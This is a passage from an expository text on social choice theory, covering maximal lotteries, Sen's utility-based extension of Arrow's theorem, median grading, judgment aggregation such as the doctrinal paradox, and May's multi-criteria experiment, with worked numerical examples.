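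Brandl and colleagues proved that, under some mild technical conditions, only maximal lotteries combine this treatment of copies with consistency between groups. Consistency means that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they combine. Random dictatorship is consistent between groups but divides probability between copies differently. Suppose we replace B with two versions, and the 35 people who like B best prefer the first version while the other 65 prefer the second. Random dictatorship gives the first version all of B's 35 per cent, although in a contest between just the two versions, the second would have a 65 per cent chance. Without probabilities, no rule can combine consistency between groups with even the weaker requirement that copies not change other options' chances.

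The original proof worked with shares of a population. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended it to electorates with a finite number of voters. The result holds only if the number of potential options is unlimited, because with any fixed number of four or more, some slightly different rules also qualify.

Whoever controls the menu can still influence the outcome. Removing an option that has no chance of winning changes nothing, but removing B from the original menu makes C certain to win. Adding B back raises A's probability from zero to 50 per cent, which violates regularity.

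Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose three people rank A over B over C, B over A over C, and C over A over B. A beats both other options by two votes to one and wins. If the second person pretends to rank A last, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each option then has a one-third chance. The second person gains from this if they much prefer B to A and only slightly prefer A to C.

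A stranger failure is that ranking an option higher can lower its probability of being chosen. When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose 20 people join the original 100, ten ranking A over B over C and ten ranking C over B over A. Their rankings cancel out, so the lottery stays the same. If the second ten then move A above B, the margin of A over B rises from 30 to 50. C's probability therefore rises, and A's falls from 50 per cent to about 42.

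### One rule that meets Arrow's conditions

Arrow's theorem also applies when a group ranks lotteries. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) avoid the impossibility by not requiring the social preference to be transitive.

Cycles in the social preference are less of a problem if the group can also choose any lottery over the available options. Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that there is then always an unbeaten choice if preferences are continuous and convex. Continuity means that a small enough change in the probabilities doesn't overturn a strict preference. Convexity implies that if two lotteries are each preferred to a third, so is any mixture of the two.

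Brandl and Brandt require each person's preferences over lotteries, and society's, to satisfy both conditions and a technical symmetry condition. They then apply Arrow's conditions. When everyone shares a preference, society must share it too, in a slightly stronger sense than weak Pareto. Independence requires society's preferences among lotteries over, say, A and B to depend only on people's preferences among those lotteries. The rule must also treat people alike and handle a rich variety of preferences, including every strict ranking of the options themselves.

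Their first theorem is that, with four or more options, such a rule can exist only if people prefer lottery p to lottery q exactly when a draw from p is more likely to be ranked above a separate draw from q than below it. For example, someone who ranks A over B over C must prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain.

The second theorem shows that, with five or more options, only one rule then meets the conditions. The rule compares two lotteries by drawing an option from each and picking a person at random. Society prefers the lottery whose option that person is more likely to prefer. This is the same as comparing expected majority margins, so the unbeaten lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

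When the options are certain outcomes, the social preference is pairwise majority. The 100 people still produce a cycle, so Arrow's theorem still holds. Lotteries alone wouldn't have helped, because a transitive social preference over lotteries would include a ranking of A, B and C. Arrow suggested in 1951 that a broader idea of rationality that took probabilities into account might resolve the paradox.

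Avoiding the impossibility by lottery requires a restrictive assumption about how people feel about risk. Someone who finds C disastrous and B almost as good as A would sensibly choose B for certain over a lottery with a one-third chance of C, but the assumption rules out this preference. If people instead weigh outcomes by utility, as they should under standard theories of rational choice, the impossibility returns unless each person sorts the options into two classes, good and bad.

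The preferences that the theorem does allow can themselves go round in a circle. Suppose someone ranks A over B over C over D and faces three lotteries:

- p gives C for certain.
- q gives A with probability 2/5 and D with probability 3/5.
- r gives B with probability 3/5 and D with probability 2/5.

This person prefers p to q, because C is better than q's result with probability 3/5. They prefer q to r, because q gives the better result with probability 10/25 and r with probability 9/25. But they prefer r to p, because r gives B with probability 3/5. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna found significant evidence of such preferences, but the preferences people have aren't necessarily a good guide when one of the outcomes is a disaster.

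### Is a draw fair?

Sometimes only a lottery treats everyone equally, though leaving a decision to chance can seem arbitrary. If two people want different things, any rule that names a winner must favour either a person or an option. Most voting rules already settle exact ties by lot, and Brandl and colleagues follow Condorcet in treating the absence of a majority-preferred option as a kind of tie. This is less convincing in the example of the 100 people, because their margins aren't equal. Split Cycle and Ranked Pairs use those margins to choose A without a draw. The maximal lottery chooses C 30 per cent of the time, although 75 people prefer B to C.

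Another objection is that a lottery is fair only before the draw. Afterwards some people have lost, and those who dislike risk may have preferred a guaranteed compromise. This matters less when the group chooses often. Over 100 lunches, the group in the example would go to A about 50 times, B about 20 and C about 30. Brandl and colleagues suggest using maximal lotteries to decide where coworkers have lunch or which song a radio station plays next, but accept that choosing a US president this way would be highly controversial.

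If the options are divisible, the group doesn't need a draw, because it can use the probabilities as shares of time or money. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates choosing among four budget proposals, three of which form a majority cycle. The rule gives weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 to those three and nothing to the fourth. The three proposals allocate 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the budget to education, so the combined budget allocates 25 per cent. The example assumes, unrealistically, that extra money for a department doesn't become less valuable as its budget grows.

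Under maximal lotteries, a permanent minority gets nothing, even if the choice is repeated or the thing being chosen can be shared. If 51 people prefer x and 49 prefer y, x gets everything, and if two people change sides, y does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) objects to this in the training of AI models, where one method aims at a maximal lottery. Random dictatorship would give y a 49 per cent share, but it requires people's first choices, which pairwise votes don't always reveal. In Sprumont's example, half of a group ranks three options 1, 2, 3 and the other half ranks them 3, 2, 1, so every pairwise vote is a tie. Every vote would also be a tie if the rankings were 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. Yet random dictatorship divides the probability between options 1 and 3 in the first case and between 1 and 2 in the second.

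A majority may also reject the lottery itself. Aziz's *Condorcet's Paradox and the Median Voter Theorem for Randomized Social Choice* shows that majority cycles can return when people vote directly on lotteries. Suppose the 100 people vote on whether to hold the draw or choose C, and each prefers whichever is more likely to give them the better result. The 40 who rank C last vote for the draw. The 25 who rank C first vote for C. The 35 who rank B over C over A also vote for C, because the draw is more likely to give them A than B, so C wins by 60 votes to 40.

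The expected majority margin between the draw and C is still zero, because it depends on how often each person would prefer one to the other. Each of the 40 prefers the draw's result to C 70 per cent of the time and is never worse off. The 35 are worse off 50 per cent of the time and better off 20 per cent, a net loss of 30 percentage points, and the 25 are worse off 70 per cent of the time. The gains and losses balance, since 40 × 70 = 35 × 30 + 25 × 70. A majority may want to cancel the draw once they know the probabilities, so a group that wants to use a maximal lottery should agree to be bound by the draw before anyone knows them.

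## Asking people for more than a ranking

Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include this information. In his version, each person supplies a utility function, which gives every option a number for how well off that person would be with it. The rule then turns these functions into a social ranking.

Suppose the 100 people have these utilities:

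| Number of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 25 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The totals are 625 for A, 710 for B and 320 for C, so ranking by total utility gives B, A, C. B ranks above A although 65 people prefer A, because 40 of them lose only one unit each by getting B, while the 35 who prefer B gain ten each.

Arrow's conditions carry over to utilities with little change. Independence now requires society to rank x and y the same way in two profiles if everyone's utilities for x and for y are the same in both. Ranking options by total utility meets this condition, because changing people's utilities for a third option doesn't affect the totals for x and y. This rule also always gives a ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

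This escapes the theorem only if different people's utilities have a common unit, and Arrow had objected that they don't. If we multiply the utilities of the 25 people by ten, the totals become 2,650 for A, 710 for B and 2,570 for C, and A wins. Sen made this objection precise with an invariance condition, which specifies when two utility profiles contain the same information and requires the rule to give the same social ranking for both.

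### Why strength of preference is not enough

Suppose the numbers measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, but only on that person's own scale. We can then multiply anyone's utilities by a positive number and add a constant without losing information, much as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. After rescaling, A's lead over C is still ten times its lead over B for each of the 40 people. But we can't say whether A's lead over B matters more to them than C's lead over A matters to the 25.

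Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds under this assumption. With three or more options, no rule can meet both the invariance condition and the restated versions of Arrow's conditions. To see why, take any two utility profiles in which each person's ranking of A and B is the same in both.

1. We can rescale each person's utilities in one profile so that their numbers for A and B match those in the other. For example, to turn 10 and 9 into 10 and 0, we multiply by ten and subtract 90.
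2. This loses no information, so the social ranking stays the same (invariance).
3. Everyone's utilities for A and B now match those in the other profile, so society must rank A and B the same way in both (independence).

On a private scale, a rule can measure the gap between A and B only against another gap, such as the one between A and C, and independence doesn't let the rule use C. The social comparison of A and B therefore depends only on how each person ranks the two. That is Arrow's original independence condition, so his theorem applies.

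### What comparisons between people make possible

The impossibility disappears if we can compare people's utilities in even one of several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main possibilities:

| What we can compare | Changes that lose no information | A rule that meets the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Only each person's own order | Any change that preserves the order, different for each person | None |
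| Each person's own gains and losses | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | None |
| Gains and losses between people | The same multiplier for everyone, with separate constants | Highest total utility |
| Levels between people | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Best result for the worst-off person |
| Whether each person is above or below zero | Any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero, different for each person | Fewest people below zero, with one person's ranking to break ties |

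If we can compare gains and losses, we can add them up. Adding 5 to all the utilities of the 25 people raises every total by 125, which doesn't change the order of the options. But it does change the result under a rule that ranks options by their worst-off person. In the original numbers, each option leaves somebody at zero, so all three tie. After the change, B's worst-off people are at 5, so B wins.

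If we can compare only levels, the total is no longer meaningful. Raising every 10 in the table to 100 preserves the order of all the levels, yet A would then beat B by 4,225 to 3,860. Maximin, which ranks options by their worst-off person, isn't affected by this kind of change. Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties with the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. In the original table, B leaves 25 people at zero, A leaves 35 and C leaves 40, so leximin ranks them B, A, C.

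Both approaches can use facts that rankings hide. Here is another set of utilities, with exactly the same rankings as before:

| Number of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 35 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

C now has the highest total, 885, followed by B with 710 and A with 425. It also gives everyone at least 8, while A and B each give some people zero. In the first table, C had the lowest total and the most people at zero. A rule based on rankings must give the same result for both tables, so if it picks a single winner, it can't maximise total utility in both.

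Arrow's theorem still holds, because total utility violates his original independence condition. It ranks A above C in the first table and C above A in the second, although nobody has changed how they rank the two. The restated condition allows this because people's utilities have changed.

### Are the comparisons meaningful?

Economists once routinely compared one person's welfare with another's. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) recounts how they stopped in the 1930s under the influence of Lionel Robbins, who wrote that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". This left welfare economics with only each person's ranking, about as much information as Borda and Condorcet had from votes.

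Robbins's objection is strongest when the numbers measure private feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that comparisons between people are easier to justify when well-being consists of something more observable, such as a person's resources or what they are able to do. The purpose of the rule also matters. A planner who wants to know which policy leaves people better off has reason to use such measures, but in an election it may be reasonable to count only how people rank the candidates.

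Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information about utility the most promising way out of Arrow's theorem. But they explain that a rule can use only people's utilities if it accepts every utility profile, meets independence, and treats two options as equally good whenever each person is equally well off under both. Such a rule must rank two policies equally if each person has the same utility under both, even if one policy violates somebody's rights.

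We must also choose which comparison to use. Sen objects that total utility ignores how utility is distributed. A rule that maximises the total would give a smaller share of income to a person who gets less enjoyment from it because of a disability. Maximin avoids this, but it would reject a large gain for 99 people if it meant a tiny loss for the worst-off person. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even if we can compare both levels and gains, the available rules must still ignore a range of distributional issues.

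### Grades and their medians

People can give more information than a ranking contains, without measuring their utility, by grading each option with words such as "excellent", "good", "fair" and "poor". Someone who calls A good and B fair ranks them in the same order as someone who calls A good and B poor, but has a higher opinion of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Arrow limited the input to rankings in order to exclude cardinal information, and so also excluded grades, although grades needn't measure the gap between good and fair.

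Suppose the 100 people grade the options like this:

| Number of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| 35 | Poor | Excellent | Fair |
| 25 | Good | Poor | Excellent |

Median grading ranks options by their middle grade. To find it, we list an option's grades from highest to lowest and take the one in the middle, or the lower of the middle two if the number of people is even. Here that is the 51st grade, which is Good for A and B and Fair for C.

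This rule meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades:

- **Unrestricted domain and social ordering:** every option has a median whatever grades people give, and the medians always form a ranking, possibly with ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone gives x a higher grade than y, the 51st grade for x is higher than the 51st grade for y.
- **Independence:** an option's median depends only on the grades for that option.
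- **Non-dictatorship:** suppose Ann calls A good and B poor, while the other 99 people call A poor and B good. The medians are then Poor for A and Good for B, so Ann doesn't get her way. The same argument works for anyone else.

Majority judgment, a method devised by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, adds a way to break ties. It removes one copy of the median grade from each tied option, finds the new medians, and repeats until they differ (Balinski and Laraki 2007, *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*). In the example, A and B each lose 21 grades of Good. A then has 40 Excellent, 4 Good and 35 Poor, so its median is now Excellent. B has 35 Excellent, 19 Good and 25 Poor, so its median is still Good. The final ranking is A, B, C. The tie-break uses only the grades for the two options, so it meets independence too.

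An average of the grades would also meet independence, but it requires a number for each word. If Excellent, Good, Fair and Poor are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, B beats A by 185 points to 170. If Excellent is worth 10 instead, A wins by 450 to 430. The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the grades. It still requires everyone to mean the same thing by "Good", so it relies on comparing levels between people, as maximin does, though maximin uses the lowest level rather than the middle one.

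As with Moulin's rules for options on a line, taking the median gives people less room to manipulate an option's grade than taking the average would. But people may care more about which option wins than about the grades, and Balinski and Laraki prove that no method in the class they study fully prevents people from manipulating the ranking.

Arrow came to see grading as a possibility his theorem had left out. In a 2012 interview, excerpted in *Nobelist Ken Arrow now endorses Score Voting*, he said that scoring systems with "maybe three or four classes" were probably the best, despite his concerns about manipulation. He found approval voting, in which people approve or disapprove of each candidate, a little too coarse.

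Adding grades to a scale doesn't help if people avoid using them. Balinski and Laraki tested their method at a 2006 wine competition near Bordeaux, where juries of up to five people graded 1,247 wines on a five-level scale. An evaluation found that 97 per cent of the grades fell within three of the five levels and recommended a longer scale.

### When people grade differently

Suppose the 25 people who rank C first are strict graders. Nobody's opinions have changed, but these 25 now call C Good, A Fair and B Poor. A's median falls to Fair, B's stays at Good, and B wins.

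In *Grading in Groups*, Morreau gives the example of two job candidates, Jack and Jill, who have each taken two tests. Mr Easy, who marks one test, gives a B for scores as low as 60 per cent. Ms Measly, who marks the other, requires at least 85 per cent for a B and may give a D for anything up to 65.

| | Mr Easy's test | Ms Measly's test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63% (B) | 88% (B) | 75.5% |
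| Jill | 89% (B) | 64% (D) | 76.5% |

Jill has a higher average than Jack, but his grades are better, so an employer who saw only the grades would mistakenly choose him and never find out.

Morreau calls a grading rule sound if its ranking always agrees with the one we would get by combining the graders' underlying opinions directly. If we know nothing about where each grader draws the line between grades, we can learn only a grader's ranking of the options from their grades, because the same opinions could have produced any other set of grades in the same order. A version of Arrow's theorem then applies if the method for combining the underlying opinions meets independence. With at least three options, no grading rule can be sound and also handle every ranking, compare every pair, respect unanimity and avoid a dictator.

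Median grading still passes all the restated conditions, since those concern only the grades, but its result may no longer reflect what people think. Balinski and Laraki accept that grading needs a common language. They prove that no grading method of the kind they study works if each person's grades indicate only a ranking, and they describe this as Arrow's impossibility.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people can share a language of grades closely enough. Different standards can cause trouble wherever people grade, including when they rate an AI system's answers, but a small panel can address this by studying model cases, using checklists and holding calibration sessions. Morreau doubts that a large and diverse electorate could do the same, and asks who could tell a voter to tick "good" instead of "excellent". Balinski and Laraki expect debates and media coverage to teach voters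 what the grades mean. Morreau thinks that's unlikely, but accepts that strict and lenient graders might cancel each other out in a large electorate. This wouldn't help if the strict graders all favoured the same option, as in the example of the 25.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

One way to make people's numbers comparable is to rescale them so that each person's favourite option gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten then has no effect on the result. Adding up the rescaled numbers always gives a ranking. This rule respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, so it must violate independence by Sen's theorem.

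In the first table of utilities, everyone's numbers run from 0 to 10, so rescaling just divides the totals by ten, which gives A 62.5, B 71 and C 32. Now suppose C's utility rises from 0 to 8 for the 40 people, and nothing else changes. Their rescaled numbers for A, B and C go from 1, 0.9 and 0 to 1, 0.5 and 0. B's total drops to 55, so A wins with 62.5, even though nobody's utility for A or B has changed and the 40 still rank C last. Without rescaling, B would still have won, with 710 to A's 625.

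The outcome also depends on which options are listed. If C drops out before the rescaling, each person gives 1 to one of the remaining options and 0 to the other. This is an ordinary majority vote, which A wins by 65 to 35.

Adding an option can reduce a group's influence on the choice between the existing options. Suppose someone proposes an option D. The 35 people give it a utility of −90, and everyone else gives it 0. The utilities of the 35 now span a range of 100 instead of 10, so their preference for B over A counts for a tenth as much. A then beats B by 94 to 71, although D has no chance of winning. Grading "on a curve", with a fixed quota for each grade, can cause similar problems, because an option's grade then depends on what else is on the list.

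A designer could instead fix the ends of the scale using two outcomes that aren't up for choice. Comparing A and B would no longer depend on C, but the designer would be assuming that the gap between the two fixed outcomes matters equally to everyone. Someone who has learned to expect little might reach the top of the scale with very little.

Voters may also rescale their opinions without being asked. In a passage that Morreau quotes, Balinski and Laraki discuss the French presidential election of 2002. Left-wing voters would have hated to see Jacques Chirac defeat the Socialist Lionel Jospin, but they were delighted when he defeated the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen. Balinski and Laraki think these voters would probably have graded Chirac as acceptable or poor whoever else was standing, in which case removing Le Pen from the ballot would not change Chirac's grades. But if voters used the full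 range of grades for whichever candidates were on the ballot, Chirac's grades would fall when Le Pen was removed, which could change his ranking against Jospin.

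## Combining judgments and the reasons for them

Groups also have to settle yes-or-no questions, and the answers to some of these can determine the answers to others. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges answer as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
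|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Each premise gets two of the three votes, but only Judge 1 accepts both premises, so the conclusion fails by two votes to one.

The problem came from legal scholarship. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of how appeal courts decide cases left out the fact that judges decide as a group. The contract case, which lawyers call the doctrinal paradox, appears in their later article, *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993).

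List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, pointed out that any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion can accept each premise by majority vote and still reject the conclusion. They called this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so every claim has a two-to-one majority, yet all three employees reject the sacrifice.

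### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. Their theorem covers any set of propositions that includes two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. No procedure for two or more people can meet all these conditions:

- It accepts every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments (unrestricted domain).
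- It treats people alike (anonymity).
- It treats propositions alike: if the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither (systematicity).
- The group's judgments are complete and consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

The case of the three judges shows why. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that the defendant is not liable. Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the court to accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the court accepts none, completeness requires it to find the defendant liable. But that finding implies that the contract was valid, which the court did not accept.

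For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs in which one judge says yes to all three questions and the other says no to all three. The three propositions still have equal support. With an even number, the judges can split equally over liability, so the court must accept either both "liable" and "not liable" or neither.

Systematicity requires more than Arrow did, because it applies one standard to every proposition. A court that requires unanimity to find someone liable, and otherwise finds them not liable, violates it. The closer counterpart of Arrow's independence is a weaker condition, that the group's answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question.

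### Which questions force a dictator

Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, combined this weaker condition with unanimity, which requires the group to adopt any answer that everyone gives. They proved that for some sets of questions, only a dictatorship meets both conditions and always gives complete and consistent answers. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, independently worked out exactly which finite sets these are. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls their formulation the generally accepted one.

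A set of questions forces a dictator when it has both of these features:

- **Chains of deduction:** starting from any answer to any question, we can reach every other answer, including the opposite one. Each step may rely on assumed answers to other questions.
- **More than parity:** the links between questions do more than fix whether the number of yes answers to certain questions is odd or even.

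A group's power to decide one question spreads along these chains to other questions, as it spread from one pair of options to another in the proof of Arrow's theorem. Suppose Ann and Bob can secure a collective yes on one question when everyone else says no, and that this yes, together with some answers everybody gives, implies a yes on a second question. Then they can also secure a yes on the second question when everyone else says no. If the chains reach every answer, the same groups prevail on every question, and we can again split a winning group until one person is left.

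The court's three questions don't have enough chains to force a dictator. A yes can lead to a no (if the defendant is not liable, a valid contract implies that nobody broke it), but a no never leads to a yes. The court can therefore avoid a dictator by saying yes to a question only when all the judges do. In the example, it would answer no to all three questions. Its answers are always consistent, because all the judges accept liability exactly when they all accept both premises. Dokow and Holzman report that every procedure that meets independence and unanimity here applies this rule to some fixed set of judges and ignores the rest, so the only alternatives to a dictator are oligarchies.

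Even these fail, and only a dictatorship is left, if the court must also say whether at least one of the two premises is true. Rejecting one premise can then require accepting the other, because if at least one is true and the contract was not valid, the defendant must have broken it. Requiring unanimity for a yes no longer works. If all three judges think that at least one premise is true, but neither premise has unanimous support, the court would affirm that at least one is true and deny both premises.

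Replacing the question about liability with "Do the first two questions have the same answer?" shows why parity is an exception. The three judges' answers stay as they are in the table, and the majority's are still inconsistent. But if the court says yes exactly when an odd number of the judges do, it answers no, no and yes, which is consistent. This rule also gives consistent answers for every other combination of votes. Hardly anyone would want to use it, since the court would say yes to a question with one supporter and no to a question with two.

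Majority voting by an odd number of people gives consistent results if every contradiction comes down to two incompatible answers. Any two majorities share at least one member, who would have had to give both answers. A court can therefore safely vote on whether losses exceeded £1,000 and whether they exceeded £5,000. In the contract case, any two of "valid", "broken" and "not liable" are compatible, but all three together are contradictory.

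### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The majority cycle among the 100 people has the same form, because any two of "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" can be true together, but not all three. We can therefore treat a ranking as a set of answers to yes-or-no questions, where transitivity limits which answers can be combined.

With three options, the questions are whether A is better than B, B is better than C, and A is better than C. Of the eight possible combinations of answers, transitivity rules out "yes, yes, no" and "no, no, yes". The other six are the six strict rankings. The majority answers of the 100 people are yes (65 to 35), yes (75 to 25), and no (60 to 40), which is one of the two forbidden combinations.

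These questions have both features that force a dictator:

- If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This leads from a yes to a yes.
- If A is better than B but not better than C, then B is not better than C. This leads from a yes to a no.
- If A is not better than B but is better than C, then B is better than C. This leads from a no to a yes.
- When the links only concern parity, the number of permitted combinations is always a power of two, such as 4 or 8. Three options allow 6 strict rankings and four allow 24, and no larger number of options gives a power of two either.

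With more than three options, the sets of three overlap, so the chains connect every pair. In this setting, independence for propositions is Arrow's independence and unanimity is weak Pareto, so Arrow's theorem for strict rankings follows.

When people can be indifferent between options, the questions become whether x is at least as good as y, and independence becomes the stricter version mentioned earlier, which treats unanimous support for a reform the same as unanimous indifference. Dietrich and List's result therefore gives a slightly weaker theorem than Arrow's in this case. Dokow and Holzman later recovered the full theorem by allowing people to abstain on some questions.

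Going the other way, from judgments to preferences, is harder. We could treat each complete set of answers as an option, but people would then have to rank all the possible sets instead of reporting the one they believe. Dietrich and List left open whether any useful translation exists.

*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) extends this work to claims about what must or may be true. Every proposition in the paper is built from the same fact by adding phrases such as "it is necessary that" in front once or more. Logicians interpret such claims using possible worlds, and here the worlds form a ring. In the simplest case, each proposition means that the fact holds throughout a block of neighbouring worlds. If the fact holds in worlds 1 to 4 and in worlds 4 to 7, it must hold in worlds 2 to 5. Overlaps like this connect all the propositions around the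 ring.

Nagai and Ono prove that only a dictatorship then satisfies unanimity and a requirement to treat acceptance and rejection symmetrically. The result depends on that requirement, which is stronger than independence. Without it, a group could adopt the rule of accepting each of these claims only when every member does. The group would never contradict itself, because members who all accept certain claims also accept whatever follows from them. As in the contract case, though, every member could veto any claim.

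### Four procedures for the court

To do better than vetoes, a group has to let its answer to one question depend on votes about others. The usual procedures give the court these results:

| Procedure | Result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Liable | The majority view on liability |
| Vote on the conclusion | Not liable | Any shared finding on the premises |
| Vote in a fixed order | Depends on the order | The majority view on whichever question comes last |
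| Choose the nearest consistent set | Three-way tie | Independence, and here a definite answer |

If the judges vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion, they find the defendant liable although two of them disagree. Judge 2 can prevent this by falsely voting that the contract was invalid, which leaves only Judge 1 voting that it was valid. The procedure can even reach a conclusion that everyone rejects, as it would with the three employees. It also requires people to agree on which questions are the premises. List and Pettit note that one person's premise may be another's conclusion, since someone can be surer about the verdict than about either of the claims behind it.

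If the judges vote only on the conclusion, the defendant wins two to one. The court can't explain why, because Judge 2 thinks there was no breach, Judge 3 thinks there was no valid contract, and a majority rejects each of those reasons.

The third procedure takes the questions in a fixed order and holds a majority vote on each one unless earlier answers have already settled it. Here the first two answers always settle the third:

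| Last question | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broken? | Yes | No | No |
| Valid contract? | No | Yes | No |

Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the verdict and, if the defendant wins, the reason for it. Often nobody plans the order. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cutting other spending in September, its earlier votes may leave it little choice but to do so, even if most members oppose the cuts.

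The last procedure looks for the consistent set of answers that contradicts as few individual answers as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, such distance-based procedures come from research on how to merge conflicting sources of information. The court has four consistent sets to compare:

| Valid, broken, liable | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total disagreements |
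|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The three judges' own sets tie, so the court needs another way to choose among them, such as giving some questions more weight. If each premise counts double, the totals become 6, 7, 7 and 9, and the defendant is liable. If liability counts double instead, they become 6, 5, 5 and 6, and the defendant is not liable, though the two sets that tie for the lowest total give different reasons. Whoever drafts the questions could produce the same effect by asking one of them twice in different words.

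This procedure keeps the majority's answers whenever they are consistent, which Pigozzi (2021) calls majority preservation in *Notes to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. It also works better when the majorities differ in size. For the 100 people, the ranking A, B, C overrules only the smallest of the three majorities and contradicts 35 + 25 + 60 = 120 individual comparisons, fewer than any other ranking.

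A group can also avoid inconsistency by leaving some questions open. With k questions, the answers it accepts are always consistent if each needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. For the court's three questions, this means more than two-thirds, so all three judges would have to agree on an answer. Since they don't all agree on any of the three, the court would leave every question open.

### Does a group owe reasons?

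Whether to vote on premises or conclusions depends partly on whether the group needs reasons of its own. List and Pettit argue that many groups do. Promotion committees, trustees and public bodies have to apply principles set by others, and must be able to show that they did. Reasons also matter when they will guide decisions in new cases, as when lower courts follow a ruling or an AI model follows principles written by a company. If a court announced only that the defendant had won, lower courts would have to guess what counts as a valid contract.

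But a group can be open about its reasons without agreeing on them. Each judge can publish an opinion, so everyone can see why the defendant won and that no single reason had a majority. The case for collective reasons is also weak for the three employees. They answer to nobody else, they would bear the cost themselves, and each thinks it isn't worth paying.

Accuracy gives another reason to vote on premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Suppose each of the three judges has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each premise, independently of the other premise and the other judges. The chances of a correct verdict are then:

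| What is true | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 61% | 49% |
| One premise | 83% | 89% |
| Neither premise | 95% | 98% |

Voting on premises is better at recognising real liability, while voting on the conclusion is less likely to hold someone liable by mistake. A small court mainly worried about such mistakes might therefore prefer to vote on the conclusion. In a large group, voting on premises is clearly better under these assumptions. When both premises are true, each person has only a 49 per cent chance of accepting both, so adding people makes a vote on the conclusion more likely to give the wrong result.

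Kornhauser and Sager think neither method is always better. They suggest that when the paradox arises, the judges should discuss the case and then hold a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges should consider whether the outcome or the reasons matter more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are.

By then, however, everyone knows which method leads to which verdict. Judges 2 and 3 both think the defendant should win, and together they can choose to vote on the conclusion. If judges support whichever method gives the verdict they want, the metavote just repeats the vote on liability. A court can avoid this by choosing its method before it hears the case, but it won't yet know how serious the consequences will be or who will rely on its reasons.

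## Combining criteria instead of people

Someone choosing alone can run into Arrow's problem too. A house buyer who compares price, size and distance from work has three rankings of the same houses and needs one overall ranking. Arrow's theorem still applies when criteria replace people, so no rule for combining the rankings meets all five conditions. But criteria differ from people in ways that can make some of the conditions unreasonable.

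Kenneth May, who had characterised majority rule two years earlier, looked for the problem in individual choices. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people who judge by several criteria will often have circular preferences, which no utility function can represent. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners x, y and z, two at a time and on different occasions, without allowing ties. The descriptions ranked the partners like this:

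| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

Seventeen students chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. Each time, they picked the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. The other 45 gave transitive answers, as someone who cared mainly about intelligence would.

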